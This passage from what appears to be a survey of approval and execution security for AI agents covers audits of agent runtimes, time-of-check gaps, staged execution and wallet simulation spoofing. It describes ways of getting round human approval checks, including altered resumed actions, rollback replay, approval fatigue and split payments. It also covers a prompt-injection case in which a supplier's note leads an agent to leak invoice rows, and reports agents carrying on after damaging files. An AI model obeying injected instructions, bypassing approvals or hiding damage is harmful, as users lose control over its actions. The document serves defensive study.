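Agent runtimes have no comparable rule, and many do not reliably tie an approval to one exact action. For their October 2026 audit, Kodathala and colleagues wrote small test programs for nine runtimes and reviewed the code of a tenth, OpenClaw, without running it. The tests used a script in place of the language model so that the results would not depend on a model's choices.

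They did not count it as a fault if the approver edited the action. They tried to change the approved action acting as a program that could call the runtime's normal function for resuming a paused run, and as one that could write to the runtime's stored data. A runtime passed if neither program could change the action, and passed partially if only the one with access to the stored data could.

| Runtime | Binding | What the tests found | Runs again if the saved state is restored |
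|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | Rejects a resumed run with different arguments | Yes |
| AutoGen | Pass | Runs exactly the code that the user approved | No |
| Model Context Protocol kit | Pass | Keeps the arguments on the server | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | Partial | A program that can write to the session store can change the arguments | Yes |
| LangGraph | Fail | Runs whatever arguments the saved state contains on resuming | Yes |
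| Agno | Fail | Runs whatever arguments the saved state contains on resuming | Yes |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | Runs the arguments in a message history supplied by the caller | Yes |
| CrewAI | Fail | A later plug-in can change arguments that an earlier one approved | No |

CrewAI's fault was less severe than the other three. The AutoGen result covers its approval step for running code, because its general function for asking a person a question does not authorise a particular action.

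The last column describes a rollback. Suppose a runtime saves its state before the log deletion, runs the deletion and then restores the saved state. The restored state still lists the approval as unused, so the runtime can delete the files again. This happened in five runtimes, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, which otherwise kept the action unchanged. Storing used nonces outside the saved state would prevent this, because restoring the run would no longer reset the approval to unused.

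A flaw can remain partly unfixed after it is published. Arun Kumar reported that versions 2.5.6 to 3.0.9 of Agno's server let a program change an approved action. Kodathala and colleagues later reproduced the attack on 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, the latest version they tested. Version 3.1.3 no longer ran an approved call a second time when a program resubmitted it, but it still ran the call again after a rollback.

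These results concern each runtime's built-in approval function. A developer can add the missing protection, for example by allowing only a trusted service to resume runs. Kodathala and colleagues also wrote test procedures for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor but did not carry them out, so the audit does not cover these products.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Some newer protocols bind approvals to actions by design. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in 2025, the user signs a *mandate* that states what the agent may buy. A mandate can cover one shopping cart, or it can set limits on what the agent buys while the user is away.

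Kodathala and colleagues attacked version 0.2.0 of the protocol's reference software, and it rejected every attempt they made to break the binding. An attacker could not hide a large payment behind a second, negative amount, because the software accepts only one amount and requires it to be a whole number. An attacker also could not redirect a payment by showing a familiar shop name, because the software compares the shop's identifier.

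Budgets need more care because payments that are each below the limit can together exceed it. Suppose a mandate allows the agent to spend €100 and the agent makes two payments of €60. The reference software detects the overspending only if the company using it stores the earlier payments and adds them up. Otherwise, both payments pass, even with a valid signature on the mandate.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also did well in their tests. It ties each approval to the whole action and accepts it only once, and it refused a substituted action. Its weakness was a splitting error caused by writing decimal numbers in Python's format. A program that follows RFC 8785 would compute a different digest for three of five sample numbers, and so would refuse an approved action that contained one of them.

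### Changed tools in the Model Context Protocol

In the Model Context Protocol, a server gives each tool a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The same call can do something different if the server changes the tool. For example, a user might approve a call to `delete_files` when the tool moves files to a recycling folder. If the server later changed the tool to delete them permanently, the call and its digest would stay the same.

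Keeping the arguments on the server stops the agent's side from changing them, but Kodathala and colleagues found that the user's answer to a server's form is not tied to any particular action by that server. The user has to trust the server to do what the form described, and the software kit's pass in the audit does not cover whether it does.

Das's draft *Execution Finality for Agentic AI* (2026) describes an attack in which somebody replaces an approved server with another that offers a tool of the same name. It also lists a changed tool definition as a danger. The draft binds the approval to the tool's name, its address and the component that will run it. The executor must also work out the pending operation again, including the tool's identity and argument format, and compare it with the approved one.

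Adding a digest of the tool's full definition to the approval record would detect a changed description or format, but not a change to the program behind the same definition. For a tool on the user's own computer, the record could also include a digest of the program. The user usually cannot check which program a remote tool runs, so the approval has to depend on trust in the server's operator.

Both drafts are individual proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but neither is a standard. They date from August 2026 and expire in February 2027 unless Das renews them. *Execution Finality for Agentic AI* lists related patent applications. Developers can still use the drafts as checklists of what an executor should compare.

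### Proofs and tests of exact approval

*Agenra* gives a precise statement of what an exact approval guarantees. A *permit* in its system approves one call and records the operation, its arguments and the identity of each stored value that supplies an argument. Let *I* be the set of permits issued so far and *U* the set of used permits, both empty at the start of a task. The system follows three rules:

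1. A trusted component can add a new permit to *I*.
2. A protected call may run only if a permit in *I* but not in *U* matches it exactly and the ordinary policy also allows it.
3. The system adds that permit to *U* before it runs the tool, and never removes it.

Every protected call that runs therefore had a matching permit, and no permit can start two calls. The proof is by induction on the steps of the task. No step can make a used permit available again, since a permit never leaves *U*.

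This exact-call theorem assumes that only the trusted component issues permits, that stored values do not change, that every protected call goes through the system, and that calls run one at a time. Much of the checking code is written in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove properties of their programs. The proofs do not cover the last step, in which Python code must run exactly the call that Lean checked.

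*Agenra* is stricter than comparing digests. If the agent looks up the September logs again and gets the same three paths, the new values have new identities, so the old permit no longer matches. The user may have to approve the same deletion twice, but an attacker cannot use the approval with identical text from another source.

Bindschaedler and colleagues address workflows in which different actions need different kinds of approval, such as a code change that also affects security settings. The component that holds the credential makes four checks:

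- The workflow passed through the right kind of approval on its way to this action.
- The decision used the policy version and earlier records fixed at the start.
- The digest of the item about to be used matches the approved one.
- Any reused or automatic decision meets the policy's conditions.

If a reviewer edits the item before approving it, the record contains digests of the original, the edit and the result. The executor can then use only the edited version.

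The evidence for this design is limited. A program that checks whether a workflow contains the required approvals gave the right answer for all 999 invented workflows. Bindschaedler and colleagues also reconstructed records from 271,035 past decisions in public data on code review, translation and writing. The digests matched in all 252,386 cases with a stored item. This shows that a system can recreate the records later, but the researchers did not test a component that held real credentials, so they have not shown that an agent could not get around the check.

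Fatmi did test attempts to get around the check, though only on one workstation and with his own company's software. His executor requires a signed approval that contains the action's digest, the policy version and a digest of the system's state. He reports that it blocked:

- 10,000 direct calls to a tool,
- 10,000 calls through a different software library,
- 10,000 attempts to use an old approval for a new action,
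- 50,000 attempts to use an outdated policy.

Another of his figures does not fit these results. He defines coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid approval. Coverage was 0.9987 when he included attempts to bypass the check, so by his definition about 13 in 10,000 attempts ran without one. He attributes the shortfall from 1 to test requests that never received an approval. But if the executor refused those requests, they should not count as executions. Until somebody else repeats the tests, they are weak evidence that the check cannot be bypassed.

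### Approvals that cover several actions

Approving every action separately produces many requests, and an attacker can exploit this by sending requests until the user gives in. None of the seven runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues could test for this limited the number of pending approvals within a run. In simulations, the attack always succeeded when requests were unlimited, and it still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials when the system limited requests and locked the agent out after three refusals. Those figures depend on assumptions about how often a person overlooks a difference.

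Kodathala and colleagues reduce the number of requests with *bounded grants*, their form of approval within limits. The user can tick "allow similar" when approving an action. The gateway then creates the grant from that action, and the user's signature covers the grant's digest. Only some fields may vary:

| Part of the action | Under a grant |
|---|---|
| Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses | Must stay exactly the same |
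| Amount | May vary up to a limit |
| Free text, such as a message | May vary up to a maximum length |
| Every other argument | Must stay exactly the same |

The grant applies to one tool in one session. It limits the number of uses and the total amount, and it expires at a set time. A user might allow four payments to one supplier before midnight, of at most €40 each and €120 in total. The agent could not send any of that money to another account.

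Free text is the riskiest part of an action to leave variable. A length limit does not stop a hijacked agent from emailing a password to an approved recipient. The formal proof covers the recipient, the amount and the number of uses, but not the text. Users should therefore avoid grants for messages if the agent can read anything that the recipient must not see.

Grants also make a careless approval more harmful. In the simulations, attackers tried to use an earlier approval to send something to a new recipient. When the approver often agreed without reading, grants raised the attack's success rate from 30% to 70% of trials, because one careless click also approved later actions. When the approver read the main fields but sometimes missed a change, grants lowered the rate from 20% to zero.

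An attacker may also split a large payment into small ones that need no approval. The gateway prevents this by requiring a new approval after a user's agents have made five changes or spent $200 within ten minutes. No grant can replace this approval. Splitting worked in every simulated trial without a limit on the total and in none with it.

European payment law also allows one authentication for a batch of payments. The European Banking Authority explains that the authentication code must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. If a user approved €100 for one supplier and €900 for another, a code tied only to the total and the payees would still match if the two amounts were swapped. A digest of the complete batch would detect the swap.

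Several permissions can also interact in unexpected ways. *Agenra* gives an example with deletions, which works the same way with payments. Suppose that an agent may pay invoices A and B once each, and the system tries its permissions in order:

1. One payment of invoice B.
2. One payment of invoice A.

The owner now widens the first permission to cover either invoice. When the agent pays invoice A, the system uses up the first permission. Although the owner meant to give the agent more freedom, the agent can no longer pay invoice B, and it can pay invoice A again under the second permission. If each permission had its own identifier and the agent's call had to include it, the agent could choose the intended permission. It could still pay invoice A twice unless the owner also limited the payments for each invoice.

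### Reusing an earlier decision

A system can also reuse an earlier decision about an equivalent case instead of requesting a new one. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow this only if the policy is the same, the relevant information matches and the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid. The system then writes a new approval record that refers to the old decision, so the action still has its own digest.

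They tested how often reusing a decision would have avoided a review in their public data, and how often the reused decision would have differed from the person's actual decision. The data contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so they could not apply that condition in the test.

| Task | Reviews avoided | Avoided reviews with a different decision, as a share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|
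| Code review | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Translation | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% |

For writing suggestions, more than a third of the reused decisions differed from the person's own. The rule for matching cases probably contributed, because it compared the preceding text and the instructions to the model but left out the suggestion itself, so a writer's approval of one suggestion could carry over to another. The translation rule similarly left out the machine's draft. The code review rule included the proposed change, which made matches rare but kept disagreements low.

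## When the world changes between approval and execution

A bound approval ensures that the executor runs exactly the approved action, but the files, prices or web pages the action refers to can still change before it runs. The *time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap* is the interval between when somebody checks a fact and when a program relies on it.

### A path that comes to name another file

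The classic case comes from Unix, where some programs run with an administrator's powers no matter who starts them. Before such a program writes to a file that a user has named, it must check that this user is allowed to write there. Suppose that it makes two separate calls to the operating system:

1. `access("report.txt", W_OK)` asks whether the user may write to the file at this path.
2. `open("report.txt", O_WRONLY)` opens the file at this path for writing.

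An attacker can create an ordinary file called `report.txt`, wait for the first call to check it, and then replace it with a link to the system's password file. The second call follows the link, and the program overwrites the password file, even though the check was correct when it was made.

The log deletion has the same weakness. Suppose the user approves deleting the three September logs, and another program then replaces the `logs` folder with a link to `/mnt/backup/logs`, where the owner keeps copies. The approved text and its digest are unchanged and the signature is still valid, but `rm` now deletes the backups. Resolving the path before the review does not help, because the link did not exist then. Checking digests of the files' contents does not help either, because the backups have the same contents as the originals.

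Such failures can happen without an attacker. In October 2025, Amazon Web Services had a major outage after its software overwrote a newer plan for network addresses with an outdated one, and a clean-up process then deleted the addresses of a widely used database service.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 repaired flaws from three agent products. In five, an approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval did not cover what the product executed. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers should bind approvals to exact actions before addressing changes in the world.

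Research on this problem in AI agents is recent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on the security of agents' actions and finds only two about the gap between approval and execution. Rashidi traces the problem to a wider fault, in which a system checks something once and trusts the result indefinitely, and compares it to a flaw in Claude Code that has since been repaired. That flaw could let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project, so, unlike the problem discussed here, it did not depend on anything changing after a check.

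### The same action with a different target

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a formal condition for agents that use websites. Let *a* be the action, *s*₁ the state of the page when the agent observes it, and *s*₂ the state when the action takes place. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent is vulnerable when

*s*₁ ≠ *s*₂ and Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂).

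In the log deletion example, *a* is the approved call. It refers to the original logs in the first state and to the backups in the second. The second half of the condition excludes harmless changes. If the service starts a new log for October, the folder's state changes, but the call still refers to the same three files.

The condition does not cover every change that matters, because an approval can become outdated even when its target stays the same. For example, an expired one-time password is still the same password in the same field, yet Jiang and colleagues rightly count its late use as a failure in their tests.

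### Ten browser agents on changing pages

A browser agent typically looks at a page, spends several seconds choosing an action, and then clicks. On the Forbes homepage, an advertisement can appear in the meantime and cover the spot the agent is about to click. A person would notice the advertisement, but the agent is working from its earlier view of the page.

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark called DynWeb from nine artificial pages that change on a fixed schedule. They added five cases on real websites, including eBay and Google Sheets, and tested ten open-source agents.

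| Kind of change | Example | Cases | Agents that failed every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it | 2 | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that passed all the layout cases choose an element from the page's structure rather than a position on the screen. If that element disappears, the action usually fails instead of affecting a different one. A fourth agent, Midscene, also reads the structure but clicks by position, and it failed. Choosing an element did not help when the price changed, because the "Buy" button was still the right button.

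These results show that the agents can fail, but they don't measure how often the agents fail in ordinary use. The artificial pages were timed to change while the agent was still planning. Some failures on real sites were also minor, such as reporting a share price that was a few seconds old.

### A check just before acting

Jiang and colleagues then added a check to an OpenAI sample application, one of the agents that had failed every case. From the moment the agent observes the page, the browser records changes to the page's structure, text and element sizes. Just before the agent acts, a program checks whether this record is empty. If it is, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the program cancels the action and alerts the user.

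Each of the 14 cases was run ten times. The agent failed in every case without the check and in none with it. Warning the agent in its instructions to watch for page changes made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

The gap shrank from about 10 seconds to about 0.13 seconds. It did not close completely because checking the record and clicking are separate commands, and the browser takes a moment to report a change.

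An attacker could try to change the page within those 0.13 seconds. Jiang and colleagues estimate the chance of success with a simple model. If the agent's planning time varies evenly between *a* and *b* seconds and the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds, a change at the best moment succeeds with probability

*w* / (*b* − *a*).

Jiang and colleagues observed planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, a 5-second range, which gives an expected attack success rate of 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. The actual attacks succeeded less often, in 2 of 1,000 trials when the change came at a fixed time and 3 of 1,000 when it came at a random time. Jiang and colleagues consider the remaining risk low in practice, which is reasonable for a single visit. But an attacker with a popular page can try repeatedly, and at 0.2% per visit, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 visits is about 86%.

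A malicious page can also avoid guessing by rewriting the form on submission, after any check made before the click. The browser built by Irshad and colleagues still catches this because it inspects the outgoing request. A check is most useful at the last point where anyone can still alter the action.

### Gaps between two tool calls

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, August 2025) was the first study of this problem in agents. It used GPT-4o, now an old model, and examined tasks in which one tool call reads something and a later call relies on it. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar and then book a meeting. If somebody else takes the hour between the two calls, the agent double-books the hour.

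They selected 66 tasks with at least two tool calls from an existing collection and judged by hand that 56 were vulnerable. This means only that a change between the calls could have made the later call wrong. They then tried three defences:

- **Rewriting the prompt:** a model reworded the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
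- **Detection:** GPT-4o read the tools' descriptions and labelled risky pairs, and a monitor looked for those pairs. It found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
- **Fusing calls:** a single tool carried out both steps without returning to the model in between. The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. That is a difference of about three tasks out of 66, so it is weak evidence of an improvement.

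The shorter gap is the clearer result. Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused call as atomic, so that nothing can happen between its parts, but the measured gap was 0.07 seconds, and something could still happen in that time. A fused tool also acts before the model or a reviewer can consider the first result. This suits a calendar booking, where a program can apply the rule "book the hour only if it is free", but not a decision that needs judgement.

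Neither study involved waiting for a person's approval, which can extend the gap from seconds to hours.

### Holding on to the object

Programs can avoid many of these problems by using a *handle*, a reference to an opened file or folder that does not depend on its name. In the Unix case, the program could open `report.txt` once and then check the opened file. If the attacker then replaced `report.txt` with a link, the handle would still refer to the original file.

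For the log deletion, the runtime could open the `logs` folder before the review and keep the handle. The executor would then use that handle to delete `2026-09-01.log`. The deletion would affect the approved folder even if the path `/srv/app/logs` led to the backups by then.

A file inside the folder could still change, because Unix deletes files by name. FreeBSD, a Unix-like system, has a call, `funlinkat`, that deletes a name only if it still refers to a file the program has already opened. Linux has no equivalent, so an executor there can instead move the file into a folder that only the executor can change, compare its digest with the approved one, and then delete the file or put it back. The executor can detect any substitution made before the move by comparing the digests, and no other program can substitute a file afterwards.

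A handle disappears when the program holding it stops, so it works well for an approval that takes a minute but poorly for one left pending over a weekend while the server restarts.

### Checking and acting in one operation

The Unix program can instead temporarily give up its administrator's powers and open the file as the user. The operating system then checks the user's permission as part of opening the file, so the program never relies on an earlier check.

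Remote services can offer something similar through a *precondition*, a condition the service tests as part of making the change. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use, has a field called `If-Match` for this purpose. A program that reads a document receives a label for that version and sends the label back with its edit. If the document has changed since, the service rejects the edit. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) note in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that Kubernetes and Amazon's DynamoDB database have similar features. Terraform follows the same idea when it rejects an outdated plan.

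The service has to test the condition and make the change in a single operation. Zheng and colleagues compared this with a program that reads a record, checks it and then writes to it separately. They used a PostgreSQL database and 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. When another program made a harmful change between the check and the write, the harmful action went through in all 1,600 trials, compared with at most 0.2% of attempts under more ordinary timing. A developer who tested only with ordinary timing could easily conclude that the separate check was safe, even though an attacker who controlled the timing could defeat it every time.

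### What a live website allows

The available remedies depend on where the action takes place:

| Remedy | Files on the user's computer | Service with a suitable interface | Live website in a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | Available for open files and folders | Available if objects have permanent identifiers | Available for a page element, but not for its meaning |
| Check and act in one operation | Available for some operations | Available | Not available |
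| Precondition | Available for some operations | Available | Available only if the site accepts one |
| Expiry | Available | Available | Available, but does not detect changes |

A browser treats an agent as just another source of clicks and has no general way to pause a page while the agent decides, so the page's scripts, timers and network connections keep running. Jiang and colleagues point out that human users do not need such a pause, and that it would conflict with the way modern sites update themselves.

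They propose two new browser features. One would briefly freeze the part of a page where the agent is about to act. The other would let the agent submit a click with a precondition, such as the button's identity and position, and the browser would click only if the precondition still held.

Either feature could close the gap within the page, but neither would control the company's server. The ticket shop could raise its price while the page still showed $500. Only the shop can guarantee the user's limit, by accepting an order such as "buy this ticket for at most $600". An agent should use an interface that accepts such orders if one exists. Otherwise, it should stop at the final page so the user can check the price.

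### How much state an approval should fix

A precondition has to specify which facts must stay the same. If it specifies too few, it misses dangerous changes. If it covers the whole system, almost any activity cancels the approval, and the user has to approve the same action again.

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, use the example of an £80 refund that an agent proposes when the limit is £100. Four things might happen before the agent pays:

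- The customer's name changes, which has no bearing on the refund.
- The limit falls to £90, which still allows the refund.
- The limit falls to £50, which rules it out.
- Another worker pays the refund, so a second payment would be a duplicate.

A check that compares only version numbers would treat all four changes alike. Lyu and colleagues' system records the conditions that justify the refund and rechecks those affected by a change. In 210,000 test runs, it always gave the result the developers had specified. But the runs covered only 15 kinds of change, so the large number mainly shows that the system behaves consistently.

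Zheng and colleagues measured the trade-off. All three of their *guards*, or checks at the moment of writing, blocked every harmful change that the stated conditions covered. The guards differed on 1,600 harmless changes and on five hazards that the conditions left out.

| What the guard requires | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Omitted hazards that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the monitored system has changed | 100% | 2 of 5 |
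| The record that the agent read has not changed | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| The written conditions still hold | 0% | 5 of 5 |

The percentages depend on the mix of changes that Zheng and colleagues chose, so they do not predict how often a real system would interrupt its users. The last column is more informative because it shows that written conditions protect only against dangers that someone anticipated, while a version check also catches some of the others.

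Even the strictest guard missed two hazards because they affected information it did not monitor. In one, an agent was about to delete a file that nothing else used when another job started using it. The same could happen with the log deletion if an investigator opened a case that referred to the third log. The file, its path and its contents would stay the same.

Adding the missing condition to the deletion did not fully solve the problem. If the two operations overlapped, the deletion could still read the database as it was before the other job registered its use of the file. This happened in all 100 trials. The deletion was safe only when both programs had to lock the file's record before proceeding. The lock added about 0.2 milliseconds, but it works only if every program that can start using the file also locks the record first.

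The approval for the log deletion needs to cover the folder, the three files with their contents, the owner's current rules and the absence of any hold on the logs. It would be wrong to require the entire server to stay unchanged, and a new October log should not cancel the approval. For an irreversible action on a single record, such as closing an account, it is safer to require the whole record to be unchanged, because one more approval request is little trouble for the user.

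### Who keeps track of the state

The runtime, not the model, should record the version that an approval depends on. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the small model Phi-4-mini gave a different version number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's version after a harmful change, so the guard let the action through. Across three models, this led to harmful writes in 4.9% of decisions, compared with none when the runtime supplied the number it had recorded.

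Models also do not reliably look for changes. Santos-Grueiro tested five models whose instructions stated the rule for authorisation. A timely notice that an approval had changed prevented nearly all unauthorised effects for three of them and fewer for the other two. Without a notice, all five mostly completed the task with unauthorised effects, even when they could have discovered the change by reading the current state. His design therefore has the service itself check the approval and use it up in the same operation that carries out the action.

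A refusal should include the reason. Zheng and colleagues studied cases in which no retry was safe. Agents retried 48.2% of the time when they learned only that the version had changed and received a possibly outdated copy of the record, but 1.6% of the time when they learned which condition had failed and its current value. The guard still has to block any retries, but the user faces fewer pointless requests.

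### How long an approval should last

An expiry time needs no cooperation from a website or service, but it is only a guess about how long the facts will stay the same. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) tested this in five simulators of self-adjusting systems, such as a network of sensors. Even without an attacker, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were correct when checked were wrong eight simulator steps later.

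They propose an expiry time that depends on the situation. In simplified form, an approval lasts for

(distance to the limit) ÷ (average recent change per step),

up to a fixed maximum. Suppose that an agent may copy an archive only while a disk has at least 100 GB free. If the disk has 160 GB free and this figure has recently changed by about 5 GB a minute, the approval lasts 60 ÷ 5 = 12 minutes.

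This method reduced the share of outdated approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. In the one simulator where Shraga and colleagues also compared performance, it left the average score unchanged at −960, while a fixed deadline lowered it to −1,200. They have not tested the method on a real system.

The formula works for quantities that change gradually, such as disk space. It cannot predict when somebody will replace a folder with a link, so a short expiry time for the log deletion would only reduce the time in which this could happen. The executor would still need to use the folder's handle and check each file.

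## Reviewing the effects of an action and of sequences of actions

Even if the executor runs exactly the approved call and nothing changes in the meantime, the call can have effects that nobody reviewed. For example, the command `./cleanup.sh` names only a script, but running it might delete three logs and a database.

### Effects that the call does not name

Many developer tools start other programs on their own. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asked to install the packages for Vite, a tool for building websites. The installation command that ran was exactly the one in the approval record. But the package manager then started a script defined in the project and wrote a file, which the record did not mention.

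Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with evidence of what the approved actions did, using six broad classes of effect, such as changing files or using the network. Forty records left out at least one class. That number fell to 17 when the researchers added general knowledge of what such commands do, and to 13 when they also added the project's configuration. A knowledgeable reviewer could therefore have foreseen the missing effects in most of these records.

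A better rule cannot make up for missing information. Suppose two installations have identical records, but one runs an attacker's script. A rule that receives only the record must treat both alike, so it either refuses the harmless installation or allows the harmful one. Choosing at random does not help, because the rule would still allow both with the same probability.

Zhang and colleagues instead predict the effects from the project's files and add them to the record before approval. In 17 test workflows, this reduced the number of missing effects from 10 to 3. However, their six classes of effects are too broad to distinguish deleting the logs from deleting the `data` folder, since both count as changing files. Their formal condition also requires only that no effect be missing, so a record that always listed all six classes would satisfy it.

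*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* argues that users should approve the change an action will make, because the same call can have a different effect by the time it runs. For example, after a user approves an email to the list `finance-team`, somebody might add an outsider to the list. The proposed system, EffectGuard, works out the effect in a trial run, asks the user to approve it, and checks just before execution that the real effect stays within the approved one.

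The evaluation used 1,377 calls proposed by language models in four controlled environments. When users approved the tool, the session or the arguments, 7.8% of the proposals had an unsafe effect broader than the approved one, compared with none under EffectGuard. The 7.8% depends on how the test environments changed, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens in real use.

Materialisation, which fills in the arguments before approval, was possible in only 49.0% of cases. It still let unsafe effects through when what a name referred to could change or a default was filled in later. EffectGuard has a different weakness if it accepts any part of an approved effect, because it would then let a transfer debit one account without crediting the other.

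### Running the action on a copy

Comparing effects would be the most reliable way to match a reviewed action with an executed one, but nobody can observe the real effect in advance. *Staged execution* avoids this problem by letting the action change a copy first:

1. The runtime gives the action a view of the files in which every change goes to separate storage and the originals stay as they were.
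2. The action runs in this view. It finds its own changes there and behaves as if they were real.
3. The runtime compares the view with the originals and lists the differences.
4. The reviewer accepts or rejects the list.
5. The runtime applies exactly the accepted changes to the originals, without running the action again.

Suppose that the agent tries to delete September's logs by running `./cleanup.sh`. After the staged run, the reviewer might see this:

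```
Deleted:  /srv/app/logs/2026-09-01.log
Deleted:  /srv/app/logs/2026-09-11.log
Deleted:  /srv/app/logs/2026-09-21.log
Deleted:  /srv/app/data/sessions.db
```

The last line breaks the owner's rule against deleting anything outside the log folder. A program can detect this by checking the full paths. If the reviewer rejects the list, all four files still exist.

Running the script again after approval would be a mistake, because it might do something different the second time. Under staged execution, the reviewer examines the list of changes, including any new file contents, and the runtime applies that same list. If a script detected that it was running on a copy and behaved well there, only the changes from that run would reach the real files. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the runtime only has to record what one run did.

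The originals may have changed since the staged run, so the runtime has to check them before applying any changes. *Aegis OS* (2026), a runtime for coding agents, examines every file in a batch before it changes any of them. It also merges compatible changes made by other agents and can run a test on the result to catch conflicts, such as one agent renaming a function that another still calls by its old name. Any human review should come after the merge, because merging can alter the result.

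*Aegis OS* has a known gap in its file comparison. The comparison misses an edit if the agent keeps the file the same size and restores its old modification time. The runtime then leaves that edit out of the changes it applies, so the edit is lost and doesn't reach the real files. A runtime that copied the whole folder back after approval would copy the hidden edit too.

### Tests of staged file changes

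*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks for which its reaction was described. The harm was permanent in 40% of the cases where the recovery outcome was known. Public reports probably overrepresent serious accidents, but these show that agents often fail to notice the damage they cause.

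Zhong and colleagues then built YoloFS, a file system that stages every change an agent makes. After each command, it shows the agent which files changed and lets the agent return to an earlier state. Only the user can apply the changes to the real files.

One test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one task, a program that was supposed to check code for errors deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted changes that looked like part of the job, such as a deployment script's deletion of the original source folder after copying the code.

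The damage in those three tasks remained staged, so a user could still have rejected it. But no users took part, so the test does not show how many would have done so. The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, which made missing files easy to notice.

On 112 routine file operations, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. The average number of permission requests fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, the same as for Codex. This count leaves out the final review of the staged changes, so it understates the work for the user. YoloFS changed the speed of reading and writing a large file by at most 2%.

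Staging is less useful if the reviewer cannot read the changes. For text, a program can show each changed line, but a spreadsheet or slide deck needs a different display. *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) shows changed cells in spreadsheets and changed slides in presentations. For unsupported formats, it shows the file before and after. In 57 editing tasks, agents scored higher when they could inspect their own changes before submitting. This is evidence that the displays help agents correct themselves, but the test did not measure whether people would catch harmful edits.

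### Payments, messages and secrets

A program can stage a file deletion because it controls the files, but it cannot stage a payment by itself, because whether the money has moved depends on the bank's records. It also cannot stage sending an email by itself, because the sender's computer cannot take the message back once another server has accepted it.

Some services can save a draft, or reserve an amount before charging it. Others allow cancellation for a limited time. The practitioner's blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends telling the user that an action will take effect in a set number of minutes and providing a button to cancel it. The agent can keep working, but the notice protects only users who read it in time. For irreversible public actions, the blog suggests approval by two people.

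Reading can also be irreversible. If `./cleanup.sh` reads a password and sends it to an attacker during the staged run, rejecting the file changes does not undo the leak. YoloFS therefore blocks access to sensitive files until the user decides, and the request shows the user the actual file's name. YoloFS covers only files, so the runtime must separately cut off or control the network during a staged run.

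### Simulated transactions in cryptocurrency wallets

When staging is impossible, a runtime can simulate the action, show the predicted result, and run the real action after approval. The real result may differ from the prediction. Many cryptocurrency wallets work this way, and thieves have exploited the difference.

Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a theft of 143.45 ether, worth about $461,000:

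1. A fraudulent website offered the victim a small payment and asked for a signature on a transaction called "Claim".
2. The victim's wallet simulated the transaction and showed a tiny amount of ether arriving.
3. The thieves changed data stored by the program on the network that the transaction would call.
4. About 30 seconds later, the victim signed. The transaction then emptied the wallet.

Here the wallet could simulate the right transaction and still predict the wrong result, because the result depended on data the thieves controlled. This differs from the Bybit theft, in which the employees signed a different transaction from the one shown on the page.

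Vumetric's *New Web3 attack exploits transaction simulations to steal crypto* (2025) reported the attack on 10 January. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto phishing scams drained $10.25 million in January*, such thefts accounted for only about $471,000 of that month's losses, nearly all of it from this one victim.

Scam Sniffer recommends that wallets repeat the simulation before critical operations, show how old it is and warn users when it is old. These measures shorten the time between simulation and execution, but the thieves could still change the data after the last simulation. A stronger remedy would be to include the expected result in the transaction, so that the network would cancel the transaction if it left the wallet with less ether than the user had approved.

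### Harm from several permitted actions

Harm can also build up over several actions, even when the reviewer sees each one accurately and the executor runs exactly what was approved. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, published in November 2026, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the individual invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to send that file to the auditor.

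The tool, recipient and file name all look right. Reviewing the effect of the last step would not help much, because the auditor would receive `report.csv`, as shown on the card. The problem is where the file's contents came from, which depends on an earlier step.

Some rules for whole sequences are easy to check. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) labels each tool by whether it only computes, reads, writes or destroys something. It calls a run *effect-safe* if:

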